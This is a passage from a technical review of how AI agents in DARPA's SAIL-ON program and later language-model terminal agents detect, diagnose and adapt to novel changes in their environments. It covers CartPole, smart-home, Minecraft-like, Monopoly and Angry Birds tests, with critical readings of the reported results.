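| Type of novelty | Trials correctly detected | Average delay (episodes) | Trials with normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (for example, different balls) | 100% | 3.8 | 93% |
| Actions (for example, balls that aim at the cart) | 100% | 8.6 | 46% |
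| Relations | 3% | see below | 99% |
| Interactions | 1% | see below | 98% |

The agent took 15.3 episodes to detect easy action novelties, 6.4 to detect medium ones and 4.0 to detect hard ones. The hard ones also reduced its performance the most.

The published delays for the other two types are misleading. The agent detected only one interaction novelty in 30 trials, so the delay should be a whole number, but the table gives 5.10 episodes. The average apparently counts each miss as zero. In that case, the one detection came 153 episodes after the change, and the three relation novelties it detected took about 74 episodes each.

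### Weibull curves against bell curves

Boult and colleagues also built a version of the detector that differs only in using bell curves for the 64 measures. At first it raised an early alarm in every trial. Even after they made it ignore any value within three standard deviations of the mean, it raised early alarms in 28% of the trials with agent novelties and 23% of those with action novelties.

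The bell-curve version detected the novelty in all the remaining trials of these two types, so the Weibull version's advantage came entirely from avoiding false alarms. The bell-curve version's shorter average delays, 2.7 and 4.9 episodes, also seem to count failed trials as zero. Over the successful trials alone, the delays would be about 3.7 and 6.4 episodes, roughly the same as the Weibull version's for agent novelties and somewhat shorter for action novelties.

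Boult and colleagues attribute the false alarms to some measures taking extreme values much more often than a bell curve predicts. Small errors in the predicted rate of extreme values matter because the agent checks 64 measures at each step. Even if all of them were independent and followed bell curves exactly, at least one would be more than three standard deviations from its mean in about one step in six.

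A Weibull curve has the advantage of being fitted only to the extreme values. The theory behind it doesn't strictly cover every measure, such as speed, which has no obvious upper limit. Boult and colleagues used it throughout for simplicity and found it worked well enough. They report only one alarm level for each version, so a stricter level might have removed some of the bell-curve version's false alarms.

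### Were the missed novelties only nuisances?

According to Boult and colleagues, the agent detects nearly 100% of the novelties that are not nuisances. This claim is correct, but it excludes the relation and interaction novelties, which count as nuisances because they hardly affected how long the pole stayed up.

The easy agent novelties and the interaction novelties both left performance within the normal range in 98% of trials, yet the agent detected every easy agent novelty within about four episodes. Harmlessness therefore does not explain why it missed the interaction novelties.

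The choice of measures explains the difference better. Different balls change starting positions and speeds, which the agent measures directly. The designers had expected relation novelties such as a tilted floor or more friction, which would show up as prediction errors, and interaction novelties that involved collisions with the cart. They suspect the interaction novelties instead changed how the balls affect one another, which the agent couldn't detect because it pools the data from all the balls. If two balls began to move in formation, for example, the largest and smallest speeds might stay the same. The relation novelties may have been too slight to stand out from the noise in the agent's predictions. The three it detected were all at the hard level.

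The test of harmlessness is also lenient, as it allows two standard deviations around normal performance. The pole stayed up for an average of 64% of the time with the hard agent novelties and 83% with the easy ones, yet 88% of the hard trials counted as unaffected.

Boult and colleagues conclude that it can help to monitor quantities that seem irrelevant to the task. They also acknowledge that they designed the agent with particular classes of novelty in mind. When the evaluators asked the agent to describe each change, it named the right object and property for all the agent and action novelties and for none of the others. It described changes by reporting which measures were out of range, so it could only describe changes in quantities someone had chosen to measure.

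### OTACON and the smart homes

The Weibull agent treats each measure separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. OTACON, which Holder and colleagues tested on smart homes, uses a single probability model of all the features.

The data came from four real homes with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. A classifier must identify from the readings which of 11 activities the resident is doing, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. Each trial lasts 200 one-day episodes, and the novelty arrives between day 30 and day 50. To get enough days, the researchers trained a generator on the real readings to produce more.

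OTACON's model, called probabilistic cross-categorization, groups features that vary together. Within each group, it sorts the training examples into clusters. It infers the number of groups and clusters from the data.

Suppose half of a home's readings come at night and 30% come from the kitchen, but only 1% come from the kitchen at night. A model that treats the two features as independent gives a night-time kitchen reading a surprisal of 2.7 bits, while a model of how often they occur together gives it 6.6 bits. If the resident starts cooking at night, the surprisal of the incoming data rises even though each feature still takes familiar values.

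OTACON also models the classifier's outputs and accuracy. It passes the stream of surprisals to a change-point detector and, if performance has suffered, retrains the classifier on data from after the estimated change.

The evaluators ran 90 blind trials for each of SAIL-ON's eight types of novelty. The table's second column gives the initial NRP, which compares OTACON's performance in the first 20 days after the change with the baseline classifier's performance before the change.

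| Novelty | Initial performance | Correctly detected | Delay (days) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disabled sensors start working | 1.03 | 0.167 | 103.0 | 0.000 |
| 2. The resident's routine jumps ahead by 1 to 10 months | 0.82 | 0.944 | 13.5 | 0.033 |
| 3. Another resident's behaviour appears in the data | 0.79 | 0.900 | 6.5 | 0.022 |
| 4. All the sensors in one room stop working | 1.04 | 0.167 | 95.2 | 0.011 |
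| 5. One to three visitors are present | 0.81 | 0.911 | 0.9 | 0.089 |
| 6. Cold makes motion sensors fire at random | 0.98 | 0.567 | 36.5 | 0.111 |
| 7. The resident pretends to go out more often | 0.91 | 0.867 | 18.7 | 0.000 |
| 8. The resident's day runs at higher speed | 1.03 | 0.222 | 48.2 | 0.000 |

Across all eight novelty types, OTACON correctly detected the novelty in 59% of trials and raised early alarms in 3%. Its detection rate closely tracked the initial drop in performance. The rate was at least 90% for the three novelties that caused the largest drops and below 23% for the three that caused none.

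Holder and colleagues call novelties 1 and 4, and to some extent 8, nuisances, and argue that an agent has little reason to detect a change that doesn't lower its performance. This argument fits OTACON better than the CartPole agent, since OTACON monitors the classifier's accuracy, among other things. But Holder and colleagues also note that newly working sensors should be fairly easy to detect from the data alone. The fourth novelty also includes trials in which all seven bedroom sensors fail. People who rely on a smart home to monitor an elderly relative's health would presumably want to know about that, even if the classifier could still infer from the time and the lack of sensor activity elsewhere that the resident was asleep.

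Accuracy is also hard to monitor outside a test. After each prediction, the evaluation software reported the classifier's running accuracy for that day, but in a real home somebody would have to check the predictions to calculate it.

### Two standard drift detectors

Holder and colleagues compared OTACON with two established methods for detecting changes in a data stream. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the classifier's error rate and signals a change when that rate rises well above its usual level. The incremental Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (IncKS) checks whether the values of each feature still follow the same distribution.

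With its default settings, DDM raised a false alarm in every trial, because the classifier's accuracy varies a lot from day to day. IncKS raised one in almost every trial, because with so many features, one is likely to drift by chance. Holder and colleagues then made IncKS wait until at least half of the features had drifted, but it still always raised the alarm too early. They tuned both methods further.

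| Average over the eight types | Correctly detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| OTACON | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| IncKS after tuning | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DDM after tuning | 0.12 | 0.87 |

Results differed greatly between homes, which the averages don't show. False alarms come before the novelty, so they depend mostly on what ordinary days are like in each home. Novelties 3, 5 and 6 used the first two homes, which share a floor plan. There, IncKS raised false alarms in 9% to 14% of trials and correctly detected the novelty in 87% to 90%. It did better than OTACON on novelty 6, with 0.900 against 0.567. In the other two homes, the same settings led to false alarms in 63% to 88% of trials.

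A simple test that checks each feature separately can work well where daily life is regular enough. OTACON's main advantage was its false positive rate, which stayed at or below 11% in all four homes.

### Novel objects in a Minecraft-like world

Novel objects are harder to detect in images when they are small and partly hidden in a busy scene. For *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recorded what an agent saw while it gathered wood and rubber to build a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft. In some episodes, they inserted objects the agent had never encountered, such as a jukebox or a block of TNT.

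Five kinds of detector were trained on more than 130,000 familiar images. NDCC trains a classifier so that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from an image to the nearest cluster. ODIN slightly alters the image and uses a rescaled softmax score. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs small patches of the image, and should reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the familiar features, and the deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of five networks.

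Besides the AUROC, Feeney and colleagues looked at two thresholds that an operator might choose. At one, the detector catches 95% of the novel images. At the other, 80% of its alarms are correct, assuming a quarter of the images are novel.

| Method | AUROC | Familiar images flagged when catching 95% of novel ones | Novel images caught when 80% of alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 0.745 | 91% | 2.6% |
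| ODIN | 0.705 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Autoencoder | 0.689 | 78% | 2.7% |
| One-class SVM | 0.584 | 90% | 0.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.554 | 100% | 2.9% |

NDCC has the highest AUROC and the deep ensemble has the lowest, but the ensemble detects slightly more novel images when most alarms have to be correct. Feeney and colleagues conclude that a ranking by AUROC may not hold at the threshold an operator needs.

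The lesson is sound, but the last column is weak evidence for it. At that threshold, NDCC, the autoencoder and the deep ensemble each flagged only one or two of the 890 familiar test images, so a couple of unusual images could change their order. The other threshold is a clearer example, because ODIN, which has the second-highest AUROC, flagged every familiar image, while the autoencoder flagged 78%. No method was usable at either threshold, even though Feeney and colleagues had tuned the detectors with examples of five other novel objects.

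Results were better for whole episodes. Feeney and colleagues tested four novelties that affect gameplay, including fences around the trees and a thief. They compared the autoencoder with a model that predicts the next state of the game from a text record of the last few steps, and gave each episode the score of its most unusual frame. The best detector added the two models' scores and reached an AUROC of 0.85. With the threshold set so that 95% of alarms were correct, it detected 75% of the novel episodes, after an average of about 13 frames.

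The detector flagged 22% of the normal episodes despite that strict-sounding threshold. The two figures are compatible because about 85% of the test episodes contained a novelty. If only 1% did, about 3% of the alarms would be correct. Scoring an episode by its most unusual frame also makes false alarms more likely, because any single frame can trigger one.

### Noticing a rise in unknown images

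A detector that is unreliable on single images may still show that a stream of images has changed. In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues studied how to detect such changes for businesses that classify pictures uploaded by users. These businesses always receive a few pictures from unknown classes and need to know when the share of such pictures rises. The CartPole agent's method of comparing episodes builds on this work from the Colorado group.

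Each test was a sequence of 4,000 images, in which 1% of the first half came from unknown classes. In the second half, the share rose to one of 24 levels from 2% to 25%. Jafarzadeh and colleagues ran 10,000 tests at each level. The simplest detector tracked the average highest softmax probability in each batch of 100 images. Better detectors compared the mean and spread of each batch's scores with those from normal data, using the same divergence as the CartPole agent. They did this for both softmax scores and scores from the Extreme Value Machine, the open-set classifier with a separate boundary around each training point.

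The methods that used the distribution of scores detected far more of the changes than the simple average did. Softmax and the Extreme Value Machine gave similar results with batches of 100, but the Extreme Value Machine was clearly better with batches of 20 or 25.

Small rises in the share of unknown images are hard to detect, even with a perfect count. A batch of 100 contains three or more unknown images about 8% of the time when their share is 1%, and about 32% of the time when it is 2%, so a single batch would often not reveal the rise. A perfect count would make a rise to 25% obvious, but the detectors still sometimes reported it in the wrong batch. When Jafarzadeh and colleagues set the threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms, the best method missed the change in 5.68% of tests. They attribute these failures to unknown images whose features overlap with those of known classes.

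### New activities in videos

Prijatelj and colleagues tested whether video classifiers could handle new human activities. They started with 409 known activities from the Kinetics collections of online videos and introduced new ones in ten stages. At each stage, the classifier had to flag the new activities and, ideally, sort them into classes. In some versions of the test, it then received the correct labels and retrained.

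The best detectors were simple classifiers with a threshold on the softmax probability, set to reject 10% of familiar videos. Prijatelj and colleagues still found their performance unsatisfactory. They dropped the Extreme Value Machine from the later stages because it did worse than the simple classifier on the initial activities and needed too much memory and time.

Accuracy overstated how well some systems detected novelty. At the sixth stage, 97% of the test videos showed known activities, so one system that clusters videos was about 97% accurate by answering "known" almost every time. A version of that system that received no labels after the start reacted to new activities fastest of all, but probably only because it tended to answer "unknown".

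Sorting the new activities into classes was even harder. Most scores were below 0.1 and none exceeded 0.4, on a scale where 0 means the system's groups are unrelated to the true activities and 1 means they match perfectly.

Prijatelj and colleagues trace part of the problem to the features, which came from networks trained only on the original activities and stayed fixed afterwards. Even systems that received all the correct labels got worse as new activities arrived. The networks also lost accuracy on familiar activities when the researchers rotated the videos or inverted their colours, changes that should have been mere nuisances.

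### Why some detectors did so much better than others

The CartPole agent had two advantages over the image detectors in *NovelCraft*, which had to work from single images of cluttered scenes. Its normal world varied little compared with the novelties it detected, and it could combine up to 200 steps per episode over many episodes. OTACON could also combine many observations, but ordinary life in a home is irregular, which makes a real change harder to distinguish from an unusual week.

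The CartPole and smart-home developers built their detectors without knowing the novelties, yet got much better results than Feeney and colleagues, who tuned their detectors on examples of novel objects. Keeping the novelties secret from developers therefore can't explain the difference in results.

The detectors also responded differently to harmless changes. The CartPole agent measured the balls directly, so it detected changes in the balls whether or not they affected the pole. This suits an operator who wants to know about a change before it does damage. OTACON mostly detected changes that hurt its classifier, which suits an operator who wants few interruptions.

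These systems could detect a novelty only if it changed something they represented. The CartPole agent's pooled data could hide changes in how the balls affected one another, and the video networks' features left out information needed to recognise new activities. The CartPole agent also checked whether its actions had the effects it predicted, and its designers had relied on those checks to reveal a tilted floor or extra friction. But the predictions were noisy, and the agent detected only 3 of the 90 relation novelties.

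## SAIL-ON planners that watched for broken expectations

Some SAIL-ON agents were planners, which choose actions by working out the consequences from an explicit model of the world. A Monopoly planner's model includes rules such as "a player can leave jail by paying $50". The agent uses these rules to predict the result of each action and raises an alarm if something else happens.

Checking observations against expectations can reveal novelty even when the observations are not unusual. A balance of $477 is ordinary in Monopoly, so a detector that had learned typical balances would ignore it. But if the player had $500 a moment ago and then paid the $50 fine, the balance should be $450, so a rule must have changed. When the rules allow only one outcome, the agent needs no threshold for how much error counts as novelty. Learned world models and the CartPole agent's simulation also compare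 predictions with outcomes, but their predictions always contain some error.

### Finding the rule that changed

The jail fine comes from Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*. Their Monopoly agent, built at Tufts University and Arizona State University, works out what changed as follows:

1. It predicts a balance of $450 and observes $477.
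2. It deletes the fact that the fine is $50 and allows any whole number of dollars from 1 to 500.
3. It predicts the balance for each possible fine and discards every fine that doesn't lead to $477.
4. Only $23 remains, so it records $23 as the new fine and plans with that.

The agent also raises an alarm if a player makes a move that isn't on its list of actions, if a move fails when all its conditions are met, or if a move succeeds when one of them isn't. Thai and colleagues first wrote the rules in a logic language that finds every solution consistent with a set of constraints. Running these rules could be very slow, so they used ordinary Python in the external evaluation.

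Detecting changes in random events still requires statistics. A single roll of eight is enough to reveal a rule change, but a loaded die is harder to detect because it shows only permitted numbers. Suppose a die shows six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth, with the other five faces equally likely. Starting from even odds, a detector that knew exactly which bias to look for would need about 200 rolls, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the die is loaded.

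### Detecting and winning in Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan and colleagues) describes an earlier agent from the same group that tracked rents, prices and other quantities. It read some directly from the game and inferred others from the results of its moves, such as the money it received for selling a property. To estimate dice probabilities, it combined real rolls with a prior expectation, which works like a set of imaginary rolls. With ten imaginary rolls per face, for example, 25 sixes in 60 real rolls would raise the estimated probability of a six from 0.17 to (10 + 25)/(60 + 60) = 0.29.

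Independent evaluators tested this agent against those of other SAIL-ON teams, using the program's early list of novelty types. Class novelties include new kinds of property or action. Attribute novelties change quantities such as rents and mortgage rates, and representation novelties include changes to the order of properties on the board and the colour sets they belong to. The detection figures are the share of trials in which an agent correctly detected the novelty.

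| Novelty | Detected (%) | Best competitor (%) | Games won (%) | Best competitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76 | 64 |
| New classes, easy | 40 | 20 | 71 | 58 |
| New classes, medium | 47 | 20 | 65 | 62 |
| New classes, hard | 48 | 24 | 29 | 43 |
| Attributes, easy | 90 | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Attributes, medium | 90 | 90 | 94 | 69 |
| Attributes, hard | 75 | 20 | 62 | 46 |
| Representations, easy | 52 | 3 | 75 | 58 |
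| Representations, medium | 32 | 13 | 78 | 51 |
| Representations, hard | 32 | 20 | 82 | 68 |

The agent detected changed attributes most often, probably because it already tracked those quantities. No competitor beat its detection rate in any row, and only one matched it, on medium attribute changes.

Its detection rate was a poor guide to how well it played. With hard representation changes, it detected only 32% of the novelties but won 82% of the games, more than it won without any novelty. With hard new classes, it detected 48% and won 29%. The percentages suggest that each row covers a few dozen trials at most, so the difference in detection could be due to chance, but the difference in games won is much too large for that.

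How the agent chose its moves may explain some of the games it won without detecting a novelty. It looked one move ahead and valued the resulting position by adding up its assets, the rents it expected and its prospects of completing a colour set. It calculated those prospects by taking the set's potential rent and halving it for each missing property. A player who owns Boardwalk but not Park Place is one property short of the blue set, so the formula halves the potential rent. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, it becomes a complete set, and the formula counts its full potential rent. An agent that reads the new colour from the board can therefore value Boardwalk correctly without reporting a change. This explanation is hard to check because the evaluators kept the novelties secret.

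### Near-perfect detection in the later trials

The later agent did much better in its own external evaluation, which used more than 60 secret novelties and at least 600 trials of 100 games each. The novelties were new or changed actions, interactions and relations, each at three levels of difficulty. Thai and colleagues report no false alarms at any level. The agent detected the novelty in 80% of trials with hard relation changes and in all trials of the other types and levels.

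The agent missed some relation changes because it never made the move that would have revealed them. In one example from Thai and colleagues, a player who builds on one property of a colour group must build on the others in the same move, or the game cancels the building. An agent can discover this only by owning a whole group and trying to build on it. If the rule applies only to the green properties, which are expensive, the agent may never own them all during a trial.

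These results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the types of novelty were different. Monopoly also suits the method unusually well. The simulator reports exact balances and positions, and the rules determine the result of most moves, so there is little noise to cause false alarms. Even here, the agent could detect changes only in things it had expectations about. It had no model of its opponents' strategies, so a change in how the opponents played would not contradict any of its rules. Thai and colleagues list the missing model as a limitation.

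After the novelty appeared, the agent won about 74% to 99% of its games, depending on the type and difficulty, against a baseline of 65%. In separate tests by Thai and colleagues, a version without novelty handling won fewer games, for example 73% instead of 90% with interaction novelties. Detecting and characterising the changes seems to have helped this agent, although it already played well without doing so.

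### Several explanations for one surprise

The jail fine had only one possible new value, but a broken prediction often has several explanations. If the price of Boardwalk doubles, there are six possibilities, because the change may affect Boardwalk alone, both blue properties or the whole board, and it may or may not extend to rents. If Park Place still has its usual price, only the two that concern Boardwalk alone remain, and the next rent paid on Boardwalk shows whether rents changed too.

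Coltrane, a planning system from Charles River Analytics, handles such cases by keeping several hypotheses at once. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, describe its model as a hierarchy of small programs that generate predictions. For instance, one program might generate die rolls from a distribution, while another generates possible distributions. When no current hypothesis explains an observation, Coltrane reports novelty and creates new hypotheses by making small changes to the old ones. It then drops those that later observations contradict.

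Preferring small changes keeps the search manageable, and Loyall and colleagues argue that novelties in a familiar world are usually small. There can still be a very large number of hypotheses. If a player lands on an unexpected square, squares may have been added, removed or swapped almost anywhere on the board, and Coltrane sometimes tracks thousands of possible layouts. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the system that alters programs written in a traditional programming language, and reports that it can restore performance to its level before the novelty, and sometimes exceed it.

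The independent evaluation of the earlier version consisted of about 120 trials of 20 games in Monopoly and about as many in Polycraft, a modified Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials for a pogo stick. Coltrane reported the novelty in 66% of novel Monopoly games and 64% of novel Polycraft games. In Monopoly, its detection delay averaged 0.32 games in the trials where it detected the change and 6.79 games over all trials, which apparently counts each miss as a delay of about the full 20 games. In Polycraft, it detected a novelty either in the first novel game or not at all.

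These percentages are lower than the near-perfect Monopoly results of Thai and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable, because these percentages count games rather than trials and the novelties were different. Loyall and colleagues also deliberately made detection harder by letting Coltrane observe only what happened during play, so it could discover a new property only when somebody landed on it.

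In their own tests of Coltrane on 11 known changes to Monopoly, Loyall and colleagues reported a perfect detection score on six. Coltrane never detected an increase in the repair costs on certain cards. They note that changes to cards take longer to detect because the relevant events happen infrequently.

Their own Polycraft tests show that detecting a harmless change can even lower an agent's score. Coltrane detected all eight changes perfectly, including a new material for the walls around the arena, which has nothing to do with making a pogo stick. After that change, its score fell from about 173,000 to zero, apparently because the planner ran out of time considering so many unfamiliar blocks.

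### Repairing a model of physics

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent designed for Polycraft, Angry Birds and a version of CartPole. HYDRA also has to predict continuous motion. Its model uses PDDL+, a planning language that describes actions, processes and events separately. In Angry Birds, launching a bird is an action, its flight under gravity is a process, and its collision with a block is an event.

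HYDRA monitors the objects it observes, how the world changes from one state to the next, and how well it performs. If these differ from expectations, it uses heuristics to guide a search for a change to its model that brings the model's predictions back into line with what happened.

Suppose a bird leaves the slingshot at 20 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees, with gravity at 10 m/s². The model predicts that it will land 40 metres away, but it lands 50 metres away. Either a launch speed of 22.4 metres per second or gravity of 8 m/s² would explain this. The flight time can show which one changed, because it would be 3.2 seconds with the faster launch and 3.5 seconds with the weaker gravity, compared with 2.8 seconds in the original game.

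This kind of repair leaves the rest of the model intact, so the agent needs far less experience than it would to relearn the game. People can also read the repair and check whether it makes sense. Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapts to certain types of novelty after only a few interactions.

HYDRA's designers assume, however, that at most one novelty occurs in each trial. They take the idea from fault diagnosis in engineering, where two independent faults rarely occur together. Without that assumption, the search becomes much larger, because a faster launch and weaker gravity could each explain part of the bird's extra distance. The designers also have to decide which parts of the world to include in the model. A more detailed model gives HYDRA more elements it can repair but slows planning.

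### Learning a step the model cannot describe

When no small repair is enough, an agent can learn the missing step by trial and error. Holder and colleagues describe an architecture by Goel and colleagues that combines a planner with computer vision, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). A violation of the planner's expectations starts both detection and adaptation. Goel and colleagues tested the architecture in Polycraft, where a complete plan takes about 60 actions, according to Feeney and colleagues. One failed step can therefore ruin a long plan even if most other steps still work.

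*RAPid-Learn* (2022), related work set in a Minecraft-like world, illustrates the learning part. In one test, ordinary trees stop producing rubber and a new kind of rubber tree appears. In the harder version, the agent has to place a tap in front of a rubber tree and then stand in front of the tap to get the rubber. The agent's knowledge base has no concept of one thing being in front of another, so the planner can't represent the required steps. The learning component still found a routine that worked.

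This removes one limit of model repair, but the agent has to experiment until it finds something that works, which may be slow or dangerous outside a simulation. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) tries to reduce the experience needed by adding a drive to explore what the agent can't yet predict. When picking up and placing objects, agents using its method needed less experience than those using earlier combinations of planning and learning.

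### When the only expectation is success

The simplest expectation an agent can monitor is that it will succeed about as often as usual. *NovPhy* tested this kind of monitoring in Angry Birds with eight novelties, each applied to five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. Three agents came from an Angry Birds competition, and a fourth shot at random. Each agent had a detector that tracked the share of levels the agent passed. The test also included 47 people, none of them experienced players.

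| Player | Correctly detected trials | Average delay (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Datalab | 0.45 | 7.7 |
| Eagle's Wing | 0.45 | 9.5 |
| Random agent | 0.28 | 15.2 |
| Pig Shooter | 0.15 | 4.8 |

The agents' figures are averages over the eight novelties, and the best possible delay is 1. Pig Shooter's short delay is based on only the few trials in which it detected the novelty.

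The levels in *NovPhy* are built so that the solution to a normal level no longer works once the novelty arrives. *NovPhy* acknowledges that this makes detection trivial in principle, since an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. The agents still did badly, partly because an agent has to succeed at most normal levels before a fall in its success rate can help it detect novelty.

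For the three competition agents, the detector compared the share of the last ten levels passed with the normal share and raised an alarm when the two differed by 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose an agent normally passes 90% of levels. If the results are independent, the standard deviation over ten levels is about 9.5 percentage points, so the alarm goes off when the agent passes seven or fewer. Chance alone would cause such a false alarm in about 7% of sets of ten normal levels. An agent that normally passes 10% has the same standard deviation, but failing all ten levels puts it only 10 points below normal, so the detector can never detect a decline.

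Even a collapse in performance did not guarantee detection. After the slingshot moved to the other side of the level, the agents passed almost no levels, yet Datalab correctly detected the change in only 27% of trials. These results probably overstate how well the agents detected changes, because the researchers chose the detection settings that gave each agent its best results.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. People played one to four normal levels and four novel ones per trial, while agents played up to 40 normal levels and 40 novel ones, which gave their detectors many more chances to raise false alarms. People could also see some changes, such as a pink pig or a new fan, before taking a shot.

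But people also did well when nothing looked new. When an existing air current became stronger, they correctly detected the change in 90% of trials, after an average of 1.2 levels. They could notice when a bird flew differently than they expected, whereas the agents' detectors needed a series of passes and failures. The agents in this test were not planners like HYDRA, so their results don't show how well a detector that predicts each bird's flight would do.

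### The military test domain

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* describes a simulated mission for SAIL-ON's military domain, in which an agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store and evade two missile launchers. If the missiles' range increases, an agent that doesn't recognise the change keeps sending aircraft on the same mission and losing them. Other proposed novelties include decoy launchers, sensors that send false data, and new no-fire zones. The paper describes these scenarios and the planned measures but reports no results for agents.

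*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023) reports experiments with an agent in a high-fidelity simulator of military scenarios. The agent's design allows for noisy observations, random outcomes and simultaneous actions, and the paper concludes that the agent can detect, characterise and adapt to novelties under these conditions.

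## Noticing a change and coping with it

DARPA wanted SAIL-ON's agents to detect a change, characterise it and adapt to it. In practice these steps can come apart, and some systems need none of them because the change doesn't hurt them. There are four abilities to distinguish:

- Resilience: performance holds up although the system does nothing differently.
- Detection: the system registers that something has changed.
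- Diagnosis: the system identifies what has changed.
- Adaptation: the system alters its behaviour so that performance recovers.

### Each ability without the next

An agent can be resilient to a change without detecting it. In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) added a chest containing every ingredient for a pogo stick to a Minecraft-like world where agents gather materials to make one. Agents that combined planning with learning never detected the chest, because they react only when an action fails, and no action failed. They kept succeeding as before but missed the shortcut. Resilience can also depend on ordinary details of the software. Kejriwal and Thomas note that a Monopoly agent can ignore a harmless recolouring of the board only if its program doesn't break on an unfamiliar colour.

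An agent that detects a change may still fail to diagnose it or adapt to it. In the Angry Birds tests of *NovPhy*, the researchers told the learning agents when the novelty arrived, so the agents didn't have to detect it. After a new fan began blowing objects sideways, an agent with an added adaptation component passed 73% of the later levels, compared with 6% for the same agent without it. With the component, the agent passed about 1% of levels when gravity was upside down, compared with 92% for people, and none when the slingshot moved to the other side, compared with 97% for people.

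An agent can also diagnose a change without adapting to it. For example, an agent in the scenario from *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* understands a change only well enough to abort its mission.

People sometimes adapted without detecting the change. When an air current in *NovPhy* became stronger and the task was simply to hit a pig, players did about equally well whether or not they reported a change. They only had to adjust their aim slightly.

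### What SAIL-ON's organisers concluded

In 2025, Holder and colleagues, including program manager Ted Senator, listed the lessons of SAIL-ON. The first was that recovery did not directly depend on accurate detection. Some agents coped because their approach didn't rely on whatever had changed. This may be why one Monopoly agent won most of its games under changes it usually failed to detect. Designers therefore have to decide how to divide an agent's effort between detecting novelty and coping with it.

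Detection can still be useful. For several of the *NovPhy* changes, players who took longer to notice the change also tended to do worse afterwards. But detection can't help an agent that is resilient to a change, because the agent has nothing to recover from. A test with many such changes will show a weak link between detection and recovery, even if detection helps when a change seriously hurts performance.

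The second lesson was that describing a novelty did not significantly help an agent adapt to it. In the program's final phase, agents had to describe each change in a language agreed with the evaluators, using the eight types of novelty. The lesson probably applies more to descriptions written for evaluators than to diagnosis in general. A label such as "interaction" gives an agent little guidance, but a planner that works out that the jail fine is now $23 can use that number immediately.

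The third was that acting agents differ fundamentally from systems that only observe. An acting agent gets feedback from each action and can experiment, while an image classifier has to ask somebody for the correct labels. Experimenting can be slow, though. The planning-and-learning agents in *NovelGym* reacted as soon as an action failed, but after four harmful changes they needed between about 66,000 and 264,000 steps of practice to recover.

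Holder and colleagues give no figures for these lessons and say that a full review of the results is beyond the scope of their article. Many individual results are public, in symposium papers and a code repository, and they show that an agent can perform well without detecting a change. Without a comparison across all the teams, outsiders can't tell how often this happened or how harmful the changes were. Holder and colleagues also found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, which makes it hard to predict whether a result will carry over to another domain.

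### Breaking one assumption at a time

Many SAIL-ON agents had special components for handling novelty. General-purpose language-model agents usually have to cope without them. In September 2026, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models on tasks in a computer terminal, such as repairing software or summarising log files. A solution to such a task relies on assumptions that the instructions don't mention, for example that the agent can write to a certain folder. The researchers' pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), breaks one of them:

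1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The pipeline keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. A language model studies the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent can see, which tools it has, what it may do and how the computer responds.
3. A model proposes changes that would break an assumption, builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution for it.
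4. The pipeline checks that the old reference solution now fails and the new one succeeds.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve a real adaptation, and no attempt may cheat.

The instructions and the criterion for success stay the same. One task is to start a server in the background. Solutions normally use nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. In the altered version, a fake nohup fails to launch the server, but launching it without nohup still works. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, dropped nohup and finished the task. In another, it kept trying nohup and failed.

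| Success rate, original → altered (%) | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |

Success rates fell by an average of 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points, or about 37%, 41% and 29% of the original rates. The third drop was the smallest in points partly because the models solved fewer of those tasks to begin with. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, lost 22.5, 21.5 and 9.1 points. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored 12 points lower on the altered ones.

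The selection of tasks favours GPT-5.5 because the pipeline kept only altered tasks that this model could solve at least once, but the changes also work against it because they target its own assumptions. The other models seem to have shared most of those assumptions, as at least 90% of each model's runs on the altered tasks used the changed component. Singh and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI's GPT-6 family, so the best agents of late 2026 may do considerably better.

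### Where the agents got stuck

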